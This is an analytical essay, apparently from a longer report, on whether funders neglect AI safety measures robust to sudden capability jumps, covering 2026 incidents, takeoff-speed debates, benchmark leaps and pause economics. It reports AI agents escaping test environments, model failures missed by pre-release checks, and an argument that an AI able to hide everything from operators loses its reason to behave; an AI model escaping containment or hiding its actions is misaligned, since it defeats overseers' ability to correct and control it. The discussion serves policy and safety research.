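Most of the responses were quick repairs. OpenAI organised its plan after the break-in around containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it added more tests. None of the responses is binding, and none involves the years of work needed for a new chip or a shielded building.

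One day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described failures by another model that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company had paused access to that model, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported "iterative deployment", releasing systems in stages and learning from each one. Its response to the break-in was much larger but followed the same cycle. This cycle works only if the next model is similar enough for the lessons to apply.

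Most of the visible new spending was on staff time and computing power inside the companies. In June, Meserole told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that the Frontier Model Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since its founding. There is no public sign yet that a donor or government has funded secure chips or SL5 buildings because of the break-ins. Congress did advance location checks for chips that autumn, but its main concern was smuggling.

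Visibility therefore seems to matter, since OpenAI accepted burdens in August that it had not accepted in June. But the effort went towards preventing another failure of the same kind. The choice of measures suggests that the time needed to install them also matters. Both companies adopted fairly robust protections that they could install in weeks, such as blocking internet access, and announced none that would take years.

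### Other causes and too little time

OpenAI said it paused in August partly because of the break-in and partly because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. It might have paused for the second reason alone. Nobody can measure how much difference the incidents made, because there is no comparable group of AI companies that never learned of them.

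Five months is too short to judge measures that take a long time to put in place. A company that asked a chip designer for new security features in August would have nothing to show by December, and might keep the request secret. Grant records also often appear late.

The type of failure probably also shaped the response. Agents had escaped from test environments, so companies improved them. If a foreign state had stolen a model's weights, companies might have shown more interest in SL5.

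The incidents also provided little evidence about how likely a jump is. Meserole argued in June that the hacking abilities of the latest models were in line with a long trend. For example, a forecast from early 2025 put the best score on a programming test at 87% in early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at that point, and Mythos later scored 93%. He calls this only slightly above the forecast, although Mythos failed 7% of the tasks and the forecast implied 13%. If he is broadly right, a funder who already thought jumps were unlikely before July had no strong reason to change that view afterwards. The lack of new money for jump-robust measures could then be because funders still think jumps are unlikely.

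### Whether preventing warnings lowers later effort

Some people concerned about AI risk also conclude from these events that companies and governments decide how much to spend on safety based on how dangerous AI seems, which depends largely on visible incidents. On this view, preventing small incidents makes AI seem safer, so companies and governments do less later, and total effort returns to roughly where it would have been anyway.

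In a simple model, companies cut their own safety spending by *k* dollars for every dollar that total spending rises. If a donor adds *x* dollars, the total then rises by *x*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 3, a gift of $100 million raises the total by $25 million, because companies spend $75 million less. If *k* is 0, the total rises by the full $100 million. Nobody has measured *k*, and it presumably differs between kinds of work.

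Research on chip controls or on ways to verify a treaty does little to prevent small incidents, so its *k* should be close to zero. Companies are also unlikely to pay for that research. They now have strong commercial reasons to pay for containment and monitoring, so a donor who funds those is more likely to be funding work that companies would have paid for anyway. The responses of 2026 fit this part of the argument well.

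The idea that incidents are useful warnings has less support. The break-ins led mainly to repairs and a voluntary accord, so more incidents of the same kind may not produce the slow measures either. Anthropic's April drive also shows that a company can increase its effort before any failure becomes public. Some safety work also makes warnings more common. For example, better monitoring at Anthropic might have revealed its first incident in April instead of July.

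The argument also depends on gradual progress. Its supporters accept that it no longer applies once AI systems can defeat every attempt to contain them, because the next failure might then be a disaster rather than a warning. A capability jump might bring AI systems to that point without any small incidents first. A donor who takes jumps seriously therefore has reason to fund slow measures now, rather than wait for another incident to persuade companies or governments to fund them.

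## Whether the gap reflects neglect or sound judgement

The measures in the five cases differ in cost, speed, credit and commercial use, and in how much they depend on rivals adopting them too.

| | SL5 security | Chip controls | Promise to pause | Capability evaluations | Responses to the 2026 break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Perhaps a third of a company's budget | A few million dollars a year for location checks; unknown for flexHEGs | Almost nothing to write; possibly years of lost sales to keep | Modest, but rising as tests get longer | Weeks of lost training, extra computing power and staff time |
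| **Time to a result** | 2028 or later | One to four years for location checks; several years for flexHEGs | None | Weeks or months | Weeks |
| **Who gets credit** | Few people, unless the company publishes a target | Lawmakers and prosecutors for location checks; hardly anyone for flexHEGs | The company, on the day it announces the promise | The testers | The companies and the White House |
| **Commercial use** | Protects trade secrets but slows research | May make exports easier but cuts sales that end in smuggling | Helps with hiring; a pause loses sales | High, because customers want tested models | High, because break-ins put customers off |
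| **Need for rivals to act too** | Strong | Strong for flexHEGs; a US law is enough for location checks | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| **Money or attention** | Small traceable grants; company spending unknown | About $4.1 million recommended for flexHEGs in 2024; location checks close to becoming law | Wide attention, then withdrawal | $96.7 million on record, mostly from governments | Two training pauses, embedded evaluators and an accord |

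Cost helps explain why no company operates at SL5, but explains little about the preparatory work. Eight of the nine flexHEG grants were for less than $1 million, which is also a normal amount for an evaluation project. Delay as an explanation is consistent with flexHEGs and the quick repairs after the break-ins, but not with Anthropic withdrawing its promise.

Credit may help explain why Congress preferred location checks to flexHEGs, but not why the promise to pause failed. These causes also don't show whether the people who chose evaluations chose badly. If jumps are very unlikely, they may have chosen well for reasons unrelated to credit.

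### The case for gradual progress

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known argument for gradual progress. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the world. Christiano counts a take-off as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

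He was not certain of this. A later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, puts the chance of a fast take-off at 40% to 50%, up from 30%. But almost all of that probability is on cases close to the boundary. The comment gives less than 10% to scenarios in which AI seems to leap from one level to another with nothing in between.

History offers some support. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps in technology in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

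*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly caused a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. For example, explosive power per kilogram had risen about fourfold over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then raised it by a factor of more than 2,000. Jumps of this size occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

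At that rate, a single trend has about a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade. But AI has many dangerous abilities, and a jump in any of them could matter. If 20 abilities each had an independent 0.1% chance a year, the chance of at least one large jump in ten years would be about 18%. The rate for an average technology is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. But a jump worth less than a century of progress could still defeat a safeguard.

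Recent AI progress looks smoother still. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index of model capability. It reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the pace rose around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

The largest step since the start of 2024 came that September, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set 12 weeks earlier. At the old pace of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken ten months, so it came about seven months early. AI Impacts would not count this jump, because its threshold is ten years of progress. But a company that had relied on the old pace to finish a safeguard just in time would have been about seven months late.

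Grace also found that jumps tend to coincide with lasting changes in growth rate. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the time of at least one such change. The rise in 2024 is a small example of this pattern. A developer who sees one surprising model should therefore expect the next ones to arrive faster, which leaves less time for repairs when more are needed.

### The case for jumps

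In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over whether a smooth build-up in technology leads to a smooth build-up in effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, accepts that every powerful system will have a slightly worse predecessor, but denies that the predecessor must have had nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the uranium pile was almost able to. Chimpanzees have most of humans' brain machinery, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

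Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to build useful systems and will find the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that AI could develop differently, not that it will. He also points to abilities that matter only when they are complete. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

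Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but they don't show that jumps are likely. He says he offers his story of a self-improving AI only as one possibility that nobody has ruled out. But AI Impacts' history contains cases that support his view. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but the record speed for crossing the Atlantic did not change until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. It then rose about fourfold at once, in 1919. Grace notes that someone following the right trends could have predicted a later case of the same kind, the arrival of intercontinental missiles.

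The feedback loop that DeepMind's researchers consider plausible, in which AI systems automate AI research, could also leave people too little time to adjust. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still too steep to ski safely. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop and the development time then halves with each generation, to 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A developer that needs four months to adjust its safeguards would keep up for two generations and fall behind at the third, even though each generation improved by the same amount.

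The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled how quickly AI could go from being able to readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives rough odds, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100: about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% that it takes less than a year, and 50% that it takes less than three years. He says his numbers are still changing and are not robust.

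Those odds suggest that *p*, the chance of a jump, varies between safeguards. A company that can retrain its filters in three months would have too little time only in the fastest take-offs, but a safeguard that takes three years to prepare would be late in about half of them. This is a crude way to use Davidson's figures, since a company could start adapting before AI reached his 20% mark. But it helps explain how two sensible people could agree about how fast AI will advance and disagree about whether to expect a jump.

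### GPT-6 Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve every game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". The step was smaller for the industry than for OpenAI, because Claude Opus 5 had already scored about 30% in July, according to ARC Prize's account of that model.

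Many news reports gave a much bigger leap, from 7.8% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different versions of the test. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had earlier reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

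A capability evaluation can miss much of what a model can do if the developer tests it with poor settings. If users later find better settings, the model's practical ability rises suddenly even though the model itself has not changed.

A sharp rise in a test score can also come from a smaller rise in skill. If a game has ten steps and the player must get all of them right, a model that gets each step right 77.5% of the time finishes the game 7.8% of the time. At 95.4% per step, it finishes 62.7% of the time. ARC-AGI-3 does not work exactly like this, but many dangerous tasks do. A hacker who fails at any stage of a break-in usually gets nothing, so real harm could rise as abruptly as the score.

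Astra was only slightly above trend on Epoch's broader index, where Epoch later gave it a score of 167. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, the trend would have reached about 165 by Astra's release, less than two months behind Astra. The difference of about two points is within the margin of error, which is about three points either way for recent models. AI Impacts found the same contrast in older technologies, where single features jumped more often than overall performance.

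The score for one kind of task rose eightfold from one OpenAI model to the next, while the broad average stayed close to its trend. A company should not assume that it can use a steady average to foresee dangers in hacking, biology or any other particular area. But the jump is weak evidence that all abilities will jump together. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and narrow goals, unlike most of the real world.

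### How likely a jump has to be

In the earlier comparison, a gradualist dollar was worth 10 without a jump and nothing with one, while a jump-robust dollar was worth 4 either way. With *g* and *r* in place of 10 and 4, the robust dollar is better when

*r* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

If the robust measure is a third as effective as the gradualist one in a world without jumps, then *r* = *g*/3, and *p* has to be above two thirds for the robust measure to be the better choice. Very few of the estimates above are that high. At *p* = 10%, the robust measure has to be at least 90% as effective, and at *p* = 50%, at least half as effective. A funder can therefore take jumps quite seriously and still reasonably choose evaluations.

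Belief in gradual progress seems to shape companies' plans. Google DeepMind states that it assumes progress will be continuous, and OpenAI defends releasing its systems in stages and learning from each one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outsiders' reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning, treats continuity as a goal, because developers could then use each model to help make the next one safe. It is harder to tell how far donors share this belief.

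Long lead times make slow measures harder to justify. If a chip control has only a 50% chance of being ready before it is needed, its *r* is effectively halved. In the example, *r* falls to *g*/6, so *p* would have to be above five sixths.

But a long lead time is also a reason to pay for something early. Take a donor who can make one grant now and another in two years. The first grant for evaluations would be worth 10 if there is no jump, and a second would be worth 5, because the best projects would already have money. A grant for secure chips is worth 4 either way, but only if the donor makes it now. With *p* at 30%, the possible plans compare as follows:

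| Grant now | Grant in two years | Expected value |
|---|---|---:|
| Evaluations | Evaluations | 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 |
| Evaluations | Chips | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| Chips | Evaluations | 4 + 7 = 11 |

The best plan starts with chips, even though a jump is only half as likely as the simple formula requires. This result depends on a donor losing nothing by postponing the evaluations. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes in its textbook that in a fast take-off developers might have to fix every weakness before they deploy a system. If so, postponing the evaluations could also do some harm, although a jump would make the evaluations less useful.

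Diminishing returns matter even without a delay. Suppose the value of another dollar halves whenever a field's total funding doubles. The best split is then *r*/((1 − *p*)*g*) dollars for robust measures per gradualist dollar, where *r* and *g* now compare the two fields at equal funding. If *r* = *g*/3, even a funder who is 90% sure that progress will be gradual (*p* = 10%) should, on this model, spend 27% of the money on robust measures. At *p* = 50%, the share rises to 40%.

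The recorded share looks smaller than that. If Longview paid out the full $10 million it had considered for chip work, that and the flexHEG grants would total about $14 million, against $96.7 million for evaluations. At *p* = 10%, that split would be right only if robust measures were about an eighth as effective as evaluations at equal funding. Some people may believe that, but they would have to think chip controls are unlikely to work, because a low *p* alone would not justify the split. The comparison leaves out what companies and governments spend on securing model weights, which could be far more than $14 million, so it suggests neglect of chip controls more than of jump-robust measures in general.

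### Side effects of a pause

These sums assume that a safety measure does not affect *p*, but a pause might. If companies stop large training runs for a year but factories go on making chips, developers will have far more computing power when the pause ends, and the next model could be much further ahead of the last. People in the field call such a stockpile an overhang. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* cites Shulman and Sandberg for the argument that a hardware overhang could cause a very fast take-off.

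Whether a pause now is worthwhile depends on how valuable time will be later. One commenter on the case for a slow take-off guesses that better methods contribute about as much to AI progress as better hardware. If so, a six-month pause now would shorten a later, more dangerous stage by about three months. The pause is then worthwhile only if a month at the later stage is worth less than two months now. Another commenter thinks research time during take-off is worth ten times as much, which would make the pause a mistake. A third objects that companies can't simply choose a slow take-off, since the speed depends mostly on the technology.

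Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more favourable to pauses. He compares their benefit with the risks people face while waiting for safe advanced AI. Assuming that other threats carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year and that about 0.75% of people die each year, he considers another year's delay worthwhile if it cuts the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each of the first few years of delay would easily do this, at least in an ideal world where everyone stops and restarts together.

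In practice he worries that an international pause could concentrate power in a few hands or help authoritarian states catch up. He still favours preparing the means to slow down, which he calls building the brakes. Preparation has fewer of these side effects than a pause, and securing model weights does not create an overhang. So the objections count much more against a pause than against the other measures built for a sudden jump.

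### Waiting for AI to help

Some measures built for a sudden jump may be more than any company can currently achieve, as Karnofsky concluded about protecting Anthropic's weights against states without a pause. If more funding could not change that, the lack of such measures would not count as neglect. And if AI systems will soon be able to design chips or check software for flaws, it may be cheaper to wait and have them do that work.

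Part of the work can't be hurried, though. Suppose a secure chip takes two years to design and another two to manufacture and install. A year from now, AI tools make design ten times faster but don't speed up manufacturing or installation. A team that starts today would have its chips in place after 3.1 years, and one that waits for the tools would have them after 3.2, so waiting loses only about five weeks and saves a year of salaries.

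That is a good argument for waiting if progress is gradual. But both teams finish more than two years after the tools arrive, so both are too late if dangerous models follow within months. Only a team that started four years before the tools arrived would have been ready. A funder who plans to rely on AI help is therefore assuming that AI will become useful for this work long enough before it becomes dangerous, which might not happen in a jump.

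Carlsmith argues that extra research labour from AI would help less with the political part than with technical safety work, because restraint depends on what people and governments decide. He does expect AI systems to make agreements easier to verify, and he thinks political attitudes could change quickly once AI begins to transform people's lives. If they do, governments will want chip controls and inspection methods that someone has already tested.

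The difficulty of reaching SL5 is therefore a good reason not to demand it of one company next year, but a weaker reason to postpone the design work, especially for a chip whose makers will soon decide its features.

### Competition as an explanation

In the comparison table, the row on rivals matches what happened better than the row on credit. Anthropic kept its weapons filters but not its promise to pause, and no company has moved to SL5 on its own. Evaluations and quick repairs, which need little cooperation, are common. Location checks have advanced because a law would apply to every American chip designer at once.

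Carlsmith gives a way to tell when competition makes restraint impossible. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the other does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the future is a compromise between what the two countries want.

Suppose a future led by your country is worth 1 to you, a future led by the other country is worth *v*, extinction is worth 0, and the compromise is worth (1 + *v*)/2, halfway between the two futures. If the other country holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Holding back is then better whenever *v* is above about 0.11, so you would want to rush only if you thought a future led by the other country was worth less than about a ninth of one led by yours.

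If the other country rushes, holding back is worth 0.4*v*. Rushing as well, with an even chance of finishing first, is worth 0.25 + 0.2*v*, which is better for any *v* up to 1. Each country therefore does best by copying the other. The situation is stable if both rush or if both hold back, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do. Carlsmith warns that a country which assumes its rival will rush can cause the race it fears.

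This is more hopeful than the usual picture, in which each side gains by rushing whatever the other does. But it fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush anyway and not want an agreement. Karnofsky suspects that some AI developers are like this. A careful company can then either use up its lead, which may be a few months, or drop out and leave AI development to others. Carlsmith thinks national regulation could solve the problem among companies in one country, but he is much less hopeful about agreements between countries.

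Competition could also leave AI companies with too little protection overall, even if each company judges its own situation correctly. Each may be right that SL5 or a long pause would hurt it and achieve little by itself. A donor who accepts this would achieve little by urging one company to stop, and might achieve more by funding inspection methods or work on laws that cover every company.

The match is still only loose. There are just five cases, and the measures that depend on rivals also tend to be slow or expensive. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that competition doesn't rule out every sacrifice. Competition also doesn't explain why so little recorded money goes to preparation, such as a prototype chip or a plan for a shielded building. The long wait for a result and doubts about whether the work will succeed remain more plausible causes of that shortfall.
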